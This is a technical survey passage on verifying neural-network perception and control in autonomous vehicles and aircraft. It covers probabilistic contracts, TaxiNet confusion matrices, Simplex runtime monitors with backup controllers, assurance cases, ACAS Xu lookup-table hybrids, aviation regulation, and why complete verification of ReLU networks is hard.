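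Multiplying probabilities is much riskier when a system fails only after several errors in a row. Suppose a vehicle leaves the road only if three successive estimates are wrong, and each has a 0.0001 probability of being wrong. Multiplication gives 0.0001³, or one in a trillion. But low sun that causes an error in one frame will probably cause errors in the next two, so the true probability could be close to one in 10,000.

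Probabilities can be multiplied if each one allows for what happened before. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divide a journey into stretches. For each stretch, they prove that the failure probability is at most ε, provided the distribution of starting states meets a stated condition. They also prove that, after a stretch without a failure, the distribution of states meets the condition for the next stretch. The probability of a failure in k stretches is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 0.15 and four stretches, this is 0.48, compared with 0.6 from the union bound.

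### ScenicProver: combining proofs with tests

A *probabilistic contract* adds a probability to an ordinary contract. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that combines such contracts into an argument about a whole system. Each contract has a probability p that a random run satisfies it, and a confidence c in that figure. The evidence can be a proof checked in Lean, a set of simulations, or an assumption, such as a sensor manufacturer's specification. When the tool joins two contracts, the results are

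p = p₁ + p₂ − 1 and c = c₁ × c₂

The formula for p applies the union bound to the two failure probabilities. The tool multiplies the confidences under the assumption that the two pieces of evidence are independent.

In the main case study, a simulated car with automatic emergency braking must stay more than 5 m behind the car ahead. A radar, a laser and a camera system each measure the distance, and the software uses the median. The study assumes that the radar is accurate to 0.1 m if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide, and that the laser is equally accurate when there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guaranteed accuracy.

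When both conditions hold, the median is accurate whatever the camera's reading. If the true distance is 20 m and the radar reads 20.1 m, the laser 19.9 m and the camera 50 m, the median is 20.1 m. A Lean proof therefore covers these scenes, which are 35 per cent of the total, and only the rest need simulation.

After eight hours of simulation, the tool established that the distance estimate is accurate with a probability of at least 95.59 per cent. The study assumes that the brakes work as specified with a probability of at least 99 per cent, so the result for the car is

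0.9559 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.9459

or 94.59 per cent, with 99.8 per cent confidence. Eight hours of testing without the proof gave 91.55 per cent, and the combined method passed that figure within 15 minutes.

A second case study, on a drone flying along a wall in wind, shows the benefit of the combined method when no test fails. Ordinary testing completed 1,752 simulations in eight hours, which gave a probability of at least 99.61 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence, consistent with the 6.9/p rule. The combined method ran 1,738 simulations, but the proof covered another 1,980 randomly chosen scenes, which counted as passes without simulation. This raised the lower bound to 99.81 per cent.

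A guarantee of 94.59 per cent would still allow more than one run in 20 to end too close to the car ahead. Both studies use artificial sensors. The braking study's simulated camera, for example, reports the true distance plus a little random noise, so the result is not evidence about any trained network. Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

### TaxiNet as a table of probabilities

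The worst-case TaxiNet study described earlier allowed the network's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. In their probabilistic study, Păsăreanu and colleagues instead measured how often each mistake occurs. They recorded the results in a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts the network's answers for each true state. For the aircraft's heading it is:

| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
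|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

The matrix then replaces both the camera and the network. If the aircraft is pointing right, the model picks the estimate "left" with probability 211/1,972, or 10.7 per cent, and the other estimates in the same way. A similar matrix supplies the position estimate. The controller acts on the estimates, the aircraft moves, and the process repeats. The program PRISM adds up the probabilities of all sequences that end in an error.

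Perception mistakes can cause a system failure in a single step. Suppose the aircraft is in the centre but already pointing right, so another right turn would exceed the heading limit. The controller makes that turn if it receives "centre, left", or if it receives a position left of centre with a heading of "left" or "straight". The combined probability of these mistakes is about 9.5 per cent.

The size of the network does not affect this calculation, but the probabilities are only estimates. The matrix contains no case of a left heading mistaken for right, so the model gives that mistake a probability of zero. By the 3/p rule, 2,101 pictures without the mistake show only that its probability is below about 0.14 per cent. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, point out that each state in the model covers a range of real positions,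 and that the network may be less accurate in one part of that range than in another. They replace each probability with an interval wide enough to allow for both this variation and estimation error. In simulated emergency braking, their safety estimates were conservative, unlike those from simpler methods.

The model can also leave out dependence between pictures. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check that rejects pictures on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. After a rejection, the system takes another picture. The check rejects 17.9 per cent of pictures, and the model treats each attempt as independent, so in the model ten rejections in a row have a probability of about three in 100 million. On a real taxiway, if glare caused one rejection, a picture taken a moment later in the same glare would probably be rejected too.

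Watson and colleagues divided the TaxiNet pictures into bright and dark ones and built a matrix for each group. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of the bright pictures but only 53.87 per cent of the dark ones. They then calculated the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line within 40 steps, if it starts in the centre and pointing straight with a probability of at least 90 per cent:

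| Light in steps 1–20 | Light in steps 21–40 | Highest probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| All pictures pooled | All pictures pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. Even the bright-day figure is much too high for an aircraft to rely on the network alone.

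### Worst cases and averages

A worst-case proof covers every input in its set, including inputs that nobody has seen. But for a camera, a set broad enough to include all real conditions also includes pictures on which almost any network fails, so the analysis rejects networks that would rarely make a dangerous mistake. Average-case evidence avoids this problem by weighting each picture by how often it occurs, but it provides little information about inputs that are rare or chosen to cause harm.

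Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, describe a hostile input in which turning one pixel of a dashboard picture green changes a network's answer from a red traffic light to a green one. A random sample of road pictures would almost never include that picture, but an attacker who has found it can use it every time. A measured failure rate of one in a million therefore offers no protection against such an attacker.

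Rare conditions are easier to test if engineers know what they are. If one drive in 10,000 is in snow, 30,000 random drives will include only about three snowy ones. Engineers can instead test 3,000 drives in snow. If none fails, the failure probability in snow is below 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence, and snow adds less than one in 10 million to the overall failure probability. In *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu suggests this method, called *stratified sampling*, for rare events. She answers the objection that the test data may be unrepresentative by saying that a system should be safe at least in the average case. Her argument supports rejecting a system that fails the test, but it is not enough to justify accepting one that passes.

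Worst-case proof suits components with a few numerical inputs and well-understood physics, such as aircraft collision avoidance and cruise control, especially where one failure could kill someone or an attacker might interfere. Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend reserving certification for safety- or security-critical uses because it takes so much computation. Average-case evidence suits cameras in stable surroundings, where engineers can collect many trials and the machine can recover from a mistake, as a slow warehouse robot can by stopping. A camera that steers an aircraft supplies images rather than a few numerical inputs, but one failure could kill someone, so it needs other safeguards, such as sensors with their own guarantees.

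### When conditions change

All these statistical guarantees apply only when inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test data. If the distribution shifts, the calculations remain correct for the old conditions but don't cover the new ones. Suppose tests show a failure probability of 0.0001 per picture, and then 5 per cent of pictures start to come from conditions that the tests never covered. The network might fail on all of those, so the failure probability could be as high as about 0.05, 500 times the tested figure.

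If engineers can list the new conditions in advance, they can test each one separately, as Watson and colleagues did with light and dark. Their method also gives a limit that holds for any order of the listed conditions, but it does not cover a condition missing from the list, such as snow on the taxiway.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, note that earlier models of perception provide no guarantee when the visual distribution changes. Their method uses a model that gives an interval for each probability, and calculates a minimum probability of safe operation that holds for every system within those intervals. Engineers then collect data in the new surroundings and calculate how likely it is that the new system fits the model. The result might be "with 90 per cent confidence that this airport fits the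 model, the aircraft stays on the taxiway with a probability of at least 97 per cent". If the new pictures differ greatly from the old ones, the confidence falls but the minimum probability stays the same. Engineers need labelled data from the new airport before they can rely on the guarantee there, and they need new data if conditions later change.

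## Monitors, backup controllers and the assurance case

A camera network without an accuracy guarantee can still steer a vehicle safely if another part of the system corrects it in time. *Runtime assurance* means checking a system while it operates and imposing a trusted action when it gets close to danger. In the lane-keeping example, engineers could not prove the vehicle safe from an output range alone, but a range is enough when the system also has a monitor and a trustworthy backup.

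### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. It has three parts, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026):

- The learned controller normally operates the machine.
- The backup controller comes with a proof that it can bring the machine back to safety, but it is usually slower or more cautious.
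- The monitor decides which of the two is in charge.

Under the switching rule, the learned controller keeps control as long as the backup could still recover the machine after the next command. The monitor therefore needs a limit on what the next command can do, which a range guarantee provides.

In the lane-keeping example, the steering corrects by half the network's estimate p̂ of the vehicle's position p:

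next p = p − 0.5·p̂ + w, with |w| ≤ 0.3

Suppose the road is wide and the vehicle only has to stay within 5 m of the centre. The backup steers by the same rule, but it reads the true position from magnets in the road and has to drive at walking pace to do so, which is why nobody wants it in charge all the time. Engineers have proved only that the network's output lies between −3 and 3. In one step, the network can therefore move the vehicle by at most 1.5 m, and wind can add 0.3 m, which makes 1.8 m in total. The monitor switches to the backup whenever the vehicle is more than 3.2 m from the centre:

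- If |p| ≤ 3.2, the network steers, and |next p| ≤ 3.2 + 1.8 = 5.
- If 3.2 < |p| ≤ 5, the backup steers, and |next p| ≤ 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 = 2.8.

Either way, the vehicle is still within 5 m after the step, so it stays there for ever.

This proof does not require the estimates to be accurate. For example, without wind, the earlier network that always outputs −3 now moves the vehicle to 1.5, 3 and 4.5 m, the backup controller brings it back to 2.25 m, and the network moves it out again. The vehicle swerves between about 1.6 and 4.7 m from the centre for as long as it runs. It is safe in the sense of the proof, but too uncomfortable to ride in. Accuracy still determines whether the vehicle is useful, but ordinary tests can establish that, because an inaccurate network now affects comfort and travel time but does not make the vehicle unsafe.

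A tighter output range lets the monitor switch to the backup later. If the network's output lies between −2 and 2, one step moves the vehicle by at most 1.3 m, so the switching threshold can be 3.7 m. The width of the road matters just as much. In the original lane, with a limit of 2 m, the same argument with a range of −3 to 3 puts the threshold at 0.2 m, so the backup would do nearly all the driving, even though the proof would still be valid.

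### Clipping the output

Clipping the output between −2 and 2, like the clamp described earlier, raises the threshold to 3.7 m without any proof and keeps working after retraining. For a fixed range, this is usually the better choice, but it also limits correct outputs. When the vehicle is 3.5 m from the centre and the network correctly outputs 3.5, the clip reduces the steering correction from 1.75 m to 1 m.

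Unlike a fixed clip, a proof can establish a limit that depends on the input, as in the earlier braking example. Suppose the network also receives the position q from the magnets, and a tool proves that the network's output is never negative when q is above 2 m and never positive when q is below −2 m. Beyond 2 m, the network can steer only towards the centre or straight ahead, so only the wind can push the vehicle outwards. The monitor's threshold can therefore be 4.7 m. A fixed clip would allow the same threshold only if it set every output to zero, which would prevent the network from steering at all.

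A programmer could also add this rule to the clip by replacing negative outputs with zero whenever q is above 2. A clip whose limits depend on the state is a simple *safety filter*. More general filters compute the smallest change that makes a command safe, which means solving an optimisation problem at every step. Jäger and colleagues list two drawbacks. For some systems, nobody can guarantee that the calculation will finish in time. Near the edge of the safe region, small changes in the state can also turn the filter on and off repeatedly, which jerks the controls and wears out the machine. Blending the learned command with the backup's command avoids sudden jumps but is hard to prove safe, because the two commands can cancel each other out. These corrections are unnecessary if the network already satisfies the limit.

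### Checking a proof's assumptions

A monitor can also check whether a proof still applies. In the robot with the slope sensor, an *input monitor* compares each sensor voltage with the contract's limits of 0 and 1 V and stops the motor if a reading is outside them. It cannot detect a sensor stuck at 0.5 V, because that reading is within those limits.

For a camera, limits on the inputs are useless, since random noise also consists of valid pixel values. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, moved the assumption to a place deep inside the network. They examined an Audi network that turns a camera picture into the next point a car should drive to and the direction it should face. They wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends right, the network never suggests steering far to the left". Their method works as follows:

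1. Choose a layer near the output, where the network has reduced the picture to a much shorter list of numbers.
2. Train a second, small network to tell from those numbers whether the road bends right.
3. Run the training pictures through the main network and record the lowest and highest value of each number. If one neuron produces 0, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.6, its interval is −0.1 to 0.6.
4. Prove that, for all values in these intervals, the main network never outputs "far left" when the second network outputs "bends right".
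5. While the car drives, check that every number stays in its interval, and raise an alarm if one does not.

The proof in step 4 covers only the last few layers, so existing tools can handle it even if the whole network has millions of neurons. The researchers sometimes also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons' values, because the intervals alone often allowed too many combinations of values that no picture produced. Using data from one stretch of German motorway, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on, and they suspect the fault lay in the network.

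The monitor checks the intervals but not the second network. If that network misses a bend, every value may still be in range, and the monitor will raise no alarm. Cheng and colleagues allow for this with a probability γ that the road bends right and the second network misses it, so the proof gives a guarantee only with probability 1 − γ. For some features, such as traffic in the neighbouring lanes, the second network did about as well as random guessing, probably because the late layers had discarded information not needed for steering.

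The weakest assumption that Păsăreanu and colleagues computed for their taxiing aircraft can also serve as a monitor, because one version of it refers only to the sequence of the network's estimates. The lane-keeping vehicle shows how this works and what it costs. If the vehicle starts in the centre, its position after k steps is −0.5 times the sum of the estimates, plus or minus up to 0.3k metres of wind. A monitor can add up the estimates and allow another step only if

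0.5 · |sum of estimates| + 0.3k ≤ 5

It blocks the third step of the network that always outputs −3, because 4.5 + 0.9 is more than 5. But it also blocks the 17th step of a perfect network, because 0.3 × 17 is 5.1. Without a separate measurement of position, the uncertainty only grows. This problem doesn't arise in the taxiing study because its model has no wind.

### Checking a neural certificate during operation

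Checking a barrier function's conditions over its whole region can take too long when the function is itself a neural network. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) checks the conditions only over the states the system could reach next.

At each step, the monitor computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a set time. This requires fixed limits on the controller's commands, such as a maximum acceleration, but not the controller's weights. A range guarantee on the controller's output supplies those limits. If the region contains no unsafe state, the system continues. Otherwise, the monitor looks for the barrier's boundary between the current state and the unsafe one, and checks the barrier's conditions there. It works through the regions in which the barrier network is linear, one at a time. If a condition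 fails, the system switches to a backup controller or takes another fail-safe action.

The monitor also has to be fast enough. Suppose it observes the system every ε seconds and the fail-safe action needs h seconds to work. A check that starts now may take up to ε seconds, and its result has to remain valid for another ε seconds, until the next result arrives. Each check must therefore cover the next 2ε + h seconds and finish within ε seconds. With observations every 0.1 seconds and a two-second fail-safe action, each check must cover the next 2.2 seconds.

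Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on a simulated satellite approaching another. An existing tool needed 50 seconds to verify a barrier network with two layers of eight neurons over the whole state space, and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. It timed out after two hours on a network with eight layers of 16 neurons. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead, compared with the 100 milliseconds between controller updates. However, the guarantee requires every check to finish on time, and an average cannot establish that.

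A longer lookahead raises more alarms. On a 16-layer barrier network known to be faulty, a four-second lookahead raised an alarm in five of 323 simulated approaches, and a 20-second lookahead in 181. An alarm means only that the barrier's conditions fail somewhere the satellite could go, so some of these approaches may have been safe. An alarm can also come too late if the satellite is already near the edge of the safe region.

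### Several backups

One backup controller may recover from more situations while another recovers faster. Jäger and colleagues built a Simplex system that uses both kinds, for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. Both follow the path by the same rule, one at up to 1 m/s and the other at up to 1.5 m/s. The slower one can recover from a larger set of positions and headings.

Before the robot drives, a program divides the possible path curvatures into narrow bands. For each band and each backup, it computes a set of states from which the backup provably returns to the path without straying more than 1 m. The computation took about 100 minutes per backup. While the robot drives, the monitor estimates the curvature of the path ahead and keeps only the states that are safe in every applicable band. It then predicts the state that the learned controller's next command will lead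 to. If at least one backup could recover from that state, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise, it hands control to the backup approved at the last check and can switch to the faster one during the recovery.

In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, the researchers reversed the steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs. The robot never strayed more than 0.982 m. Using two backups gave the learned controller slightly more freedom. With both, the faulty controller drifted 0.44 m on average before the monitor intervened, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m for the single backups.

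The physical robot did much worse at first. With the same one-step prediction, it strayed from its path by up to 11.44 m, because real wheels slip and real motors take time to respond. Making the monitor look further ahead helped:

| Prediction | Result on circular tracks with the physical robot |
|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | Violations with every backup arrangement |
| 5 steps | Violations with every backup arrangement |
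| 10 steps | None with a single backup; 3 in 43 interventions with both |
| 15 steps | None; largest deviation 0.68 m |

The violations with the ten-step prediction happened when the monitor switched to the faster backup. The researchers then used a 12-step prediction to supervise a neural network that had learned to drive from human examples. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path, with about one short intervention per run. These results are good, but they come from tests, while the proof covers the equations. The researchers chose the longer prediction by trial to add a margin.

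### False alarms, delays and shared faults

Every monitor intervenes in some situations that would have turned out well. At 3.3 m from the centre of the wide road, a perfect network would bring the vehicle back to about 1.65 m, but the backup takes over anyway. How much this matters depends on the backup. Stopping a warehouse robot unnecessarily wastes a few seconds, but stopping a car on a motorway could cause a crash.

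Making a monitor less sensitive can hide real danger. Jäger and colleagues' monitor estimates the path's curvature from nearby points. Sensor noise causes false alarms if the monitor uses few points, but it can underestimate a sharp bend if it uses many. They chose few points for the idealised simulation and many for the physical robot.

Delay reduces the room for the learned controller too. Suppose the lane vehicle's monitor needs one step to react, so that the network can act once more after the vehicle crosses the threshold. The network could then move the vehicle 3.6 m before the backup takes over, so the threshold drops from 3.2 m to 1.4 m. With a delay of two steps, no threshold works, because three steps could move the vehicle 5.4 m. If the network's output lies between −2 and 2, however, three steps move the vehicle at most 3.9 m and a threshold of 1.1 m is still safe, so a tighter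 range can make up for a slow monitor. Computing time does not always cause the delay. On the delivery robot, each decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, out of a control period of 50 milliseconds.

An error in the monitor's own measurement also lowers the threshold. If the magnet measurement can be off by 0.2 m, the monitor has to switch at a reading of 3 m.

The most serious weakness is a monitor that shares a sensor with the network. Suppose the lane vehicle has no magnets and its monitor uses the network's estimate. If glare makes the network output 0 for every picture, the monitor never switches to the backup, and a steady wind pushes the vehicle past the 5 m limit on the 17th step. The proof of the switching rule is still correct, but its assumption that the monitor receives the true position is false. A backup that used the same camera would not help.

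A monitor also protects only against the dangers it checks for. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands, for example to skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted area. Their Simplex monitor, which checked for dangers such as collisions, detected none of these faults in 108 runs. The car completed its mission in 44 per cent of the runs, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the mission could still succeed detected 59 per cent of the faults and raised the success rate to 73 per cent.

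### An assurance case for the lane-keeping vehicle

An *assurance case* collects such evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson ask for evidence that covers all the requirements and operating conditions, relates to the system's actual use, and states its limitations and assumptions. They note that for a car, it is more meaningful to show that a network copes with changes in the weather than with changes in image contrast.

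Here is a short case for the claim that the lane vehicle stays within 5 m of the centre throughout every journey on a particular road:

| | Claim | Evidence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The network's estimate is always between −3 and 3 | Range analysis, or a clip | Proof |
| 2 | The steering moves the vehicle sideways by half the estimate | Trials on a track | Test |
| 3 | Wind and bumps add at most 0.3 m per step | Measurements on the road; comparison of predicted and measured positions during each journey | Test and monitoring |
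| 4 | The magnets give the true position | Trials; comparison with a second sensor during each journey | Test and monitoring |
| 5 | The monitor chooses the controller before each command | Timing measurements | Test |
| 6 | If claims 1 to 5 hold, a step under the network's control ends within 5 m | 3.2 + 1.8 = 5 | Proof |
| 7 | If claims 2 to 5 hold, a step under the backup's control ends within 2.8 m | 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 = 2.8 | Proof |
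| 8 | The vehicle starts within 5 m of the centre | Position check before departure | Monitoring |

The main claim follows from claims 6, 7 and 8 by induction over the steps. None of the eight claims requires the network to be accurate. Claim 1 implies nothing about the road until the other claims connect it to the vehicle's movement. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that verified properties of a model give practical assurance only when engineers connect them to the system's requirements.

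The proofs are the strongest part of this case, but they don't determine its overall strength. Suppose claim 4 rests on 3,000 independent journeys without a sensor fault. By the 3/p rule, this shows with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of a fault is below one in 1,000 per journey. The whole case can't support a much better figure than that, however carefully a tool has verified the network. An engineer who wants a safer vehicle would do better to work next on the magnets, or on a second sensor that fails for different reasons.

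The claim in the assurance case is also worded to cover only the vehicle's distance from the centre of the road, so the case would be just as convincing if the vehicle hit a parked car 2 m from the centre.

### Stored table entries as a backup for ACAS Xu

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks replace lookup tables that contain an advisory for every situation on a grid. The tables are the specification, so a tool can check whether the network gives the right answer, which is rarely possible for a learned component. But a system that used the tables would need at least 4 GiB of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), and the latest version of one flight-management computer has only 512 MB.

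The networks are much smaller than the lookup tables but often disagree with them in the situations that matter most, where the tables require a turn. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables only 57 to 70 per cent of the time when a turn was required, compared with 92 to 99 per cent when the tables gave "clear of conflict". An overall average would hide this difference, because most situations need no turn.

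In 2021, Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid that uses the network only where a tool has proved it right. Christensen and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Divide the input space into boxes along the table's grid lines.
2. For each box, try to prove that every advisory the network can give there agrees with the table. DeepPoly's linear bounds settle many boxes quickly, and slower, more exact tools try the others.
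3. Store the table's entries for every box without a proof.
4. In flight, check whether the current situation is in a stored box. If it is, use the table's advisory, and otherwise use the network's.

This design works like a Simplex system that uses a list of failed proofs to decide when to switch controllers. The 2021 test used 304,000 boxes, with the aircraft's speeds and one other variable fixed. In one version, the stored entries took up only 162 kB, but the networks took up 122 MB. The design guarantees accuracy relative to the table, including between grid points.

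Christensen and colleagues built a newer version for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems that give horizontal and vertical advisories. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored the points where the advisory differed from the table's, rather than proving anything about boxes. In flight, the system rounds each situation to the nearest grid point. It is therefore guaranteed to agree with the table at every grid point, but the guarantee does not cover situations between grid points, where the advisory depends on rounding.

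Their figures invite a comparison that they do not make. Because the system gives advisories only at grid points, a plain list with one byte per grid point would do the same job:

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the hybrid | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Size of a plain list of advisories | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

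Christensen and colleagues report that the hybrid is almost three orders of magnitude smaller for HCAS, and slightly more than one for VCAS, than the 4 GiB table, which belongs to a much larger system. For both simplified systems, the plain list is smaller than the hybrid. The researchers estimate that more compact storage would shrink the VCAS hybrid to about 20 MiB, making it smaller than the list. A network might save much more memory in the full ACAS Xu system, which could have about 1.2 billion grid points in each part, but their experiments don't test this.

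Boniol and colleagues turn each table into a *binary decision diagram* instead of a neural network. The diagram is a graph of yes-or-no questions about the situation, with identical branches merged. For one table with nearly 90 million situations, the diagram has 483,638 nodes and gives the same advisory as the table at every grid point. When a complete table of correct answers exists, this is a strong argument against using a learned component. The approach does not help with a camera, because nobody can write such a table for its images.

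### Regulators and standards

Aviation authorities are still working out what evidence they will accept for learned components. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA asks applicants to quantify how well a network generalises, verify it against its requirements, and show that it behaves stably throughout its intended operating conditions. EASA also acknowledges that statistical generalisation bounds are usually too loose for large networks.

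Christensen and colleagues conclude that no finite set of tests can meet these objectives for every possible input, which leaves a role for proofs and exhaustive checks. They argue that their hybrid meets several of the objectives by construction, since it leaves no errors on the grid. This is their own reading, not a decision by EASA. They also note that machine learning has so far fitted into conventional development standards only for a few applications of low or moderate criticality, such as a network that recognises runway signs.

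EASA has since released Proposed Issue 03 for comment, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and a third level of applications. The draft splits the objective on generalisation in two, and Christensen and colleagues claim that exhaustive checking satisfies only the part about the finished network. The other part requires a bound in advance, which would still have to come from statistics.

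Binding rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on NPA 2025-07 (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). The proposal gives technical guidance in line with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this guidance to particular areas of aviation (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). In a September 2026 paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA still described its approach in terms of NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026).

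The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also issued initial guidance. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing what will be the main industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. Their 2025 presentation to an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but Christensen and colleagues still called the standard forthcoming in August 2026. Outside aviation, the international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) sets out how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Robustness here concerns how much the output changes when the input changes, so a network whose answers are consistently wrong can still be assessed as robust.

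Components that keep learning will take longer. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's list of documents, includes a study of the questions about reinforcement learning that ED-324 does not settle, with a target date of June 2027.

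## What cannot be proved, and why

Engineers may be unable to supply a proof that a standard requires, for any of four reasons. The question may be one that no method can settle, even with unlimited time. A method may exist but take too long. The proof may hold for the mathematical model of the network but not for the program that runs it. Or nobody may know how to write the requirement as a formula. Faster computers reduce the time a proof takes, but they don't help engineers express a requirement as a formula.

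### Recurrent networks and undecidable questions

A *recurrent* network feeds some of its results back in as inputs and can run for any number of steps. If such networks calculate with exact fractions, no single method can decide for all of them whether a network's output will ever exceed a given limit.

The reason is that these networks can carry out any computer program, as Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s. Their construction stores a list of bits of any length in a single number. Write the list as a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 for a zero and 3 for a one, so that the list "1, 0" becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. Let q be the stored number, and let clip(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), the small one-input network from the beginning. Three simple calculations then handle the list:

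- To read the first bit, calculate clip(4q − 2). For 13/16 this is clip(1.25), which is 1.
- To remove that bit, replace q with 4q − 2 × bit − 1. This leaves 1/4, the code for the list "0".
- To put a new bit b at the front, replace q with (q + 2b + 1)/4.

Two such lists can act as the memory of a general-purpose computer. If the network has an output that jumps from 0 to 1 when its program stops, then proving whether that output ever exceeds 0.5 means proving whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program. Mathematicians call such a question *undecidable*.

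None of this applies to one pass through a fixed ReLU network. With n neurons there are at most 2ⁿ on/off patterns, and a linear program can check each one, so a complete method always finishes eventually. The same is true of a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps, because a tool can treat each step as another layer.

The undecidability result also does not strictly apply to real computers, because they have limited memory. A recurrent network that stores ten 32-bit numbers and receives no new inputs has at most 2³²⁰ states, so it must eventually repeat one. This makes the question decidable in principle, but checking that many states is infeasible.

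Proofs about particular systems are also still possible, because undecidability means only that no single method will work for every system. For example, a one-step argument proved that the lane-keeping vehicle stays in its lane however long it runs.

### Why verifying ReLU networks takes so long

For a single pass, the obstacle is time. Verifying ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) credit this result to the 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues that introduced Reluplex. If a property is false, anyone with a counterexample can confirm it quickly by running the network. A fast method for verifying all ReLU networks would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to confirm, including many scheduling and routing problems for which nobody has found one.

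The proof turns a logical formula into a network, much as the SAT ReLU benchmark does. Take the formula "(a or b) and (not a or b)". The network computes

y = ReLU(1 − a − b) + ReLU(a − b) + s(a) + s(b)

As in the benchmark, the first two terms check the clauses, and s(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) rules out inputs between 0 and 1. No term can be negative, so y is zero only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. Setting a = 0 and b = 1 gives y = 0, so the formula can be true. If we add the clause "not b", which contributes ReLU(b), no inputs make every clause true, so y is always above zero. Proving this bound on y therefore proves that the formula can never be true. Deciding whether a formula can be true is NP-complete, and the network is only slightly larger than the formula, so verifying the network is at least as hard.

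The problem stays hard even if an approximate answer is acceptable. Suppose each clause has at most three parts. If the formula can never be true but y were below ¼, every input would be within ¼ of 0 or 1, and rounding the inputs would make at least one clause false. Before rounding, that clause's neuron would output more than 1 − 3 × ¼ = ¼, which contradicts y being below ¼. So the lowest output is 0 if the formula can be true and at least ¼ if it can't, and a method that found the lowest output to within 0.1 would show whether the formula can be true.

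However, NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false values, yet four tools solved every SAT ReLU instance in the 2026 competition. NP-completeness makes it very unlikely that anyone will find a method that is fast and complete for all networks, but it doesn't show that any particular controller is hard to verify.

### Limits of the faster methods

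Since exact answers can take so long, most tools start with bounds that are faster to compute. These bounds have their own limits, which more computing time cannot remove.

The two-input network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with inputs between −1 and 1, has a true maximum of 2. Bounding its two neurons separately with straight lines gave an upper limit of 3, and no other choice of lines would give a lower one. Each ReLU receives a value z between −2 and 2, so its graph includes the points (−2, 0) and (2, 2). A *convex* region contains the straight line between any two of its points, so any convex region around the graph also contains (1, 1.5). At the network input (1, 0), both ReLUs receive 1, so a method that puts a separate convex region around each neuron's graph must allow both to output 1.5 and cannot prove a limit below 3.

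Salman and colleagues named this the *convex relaxation barrier* in 2019. They used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds that such methods could give on larger networks, and found that these bounds did not close much of the gap between what existing tools could prove and what attacks could refute. The barrier applies only to methods that approximate neurons one at a time without splitting into cases. Treating the two neurons jointly or splitting into cases gave the exact answer of 2. Certified training can also avoid the problem by producing a network for which bounds computed one neuron at a time are tight.

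Interval arithmetic is even weaker. Suppose a network with one hidden layer outputs |x| for every x between −1 and 1. Its output is a sum of one term per hidden neuron, and each term either never falls or never rises as x increases.

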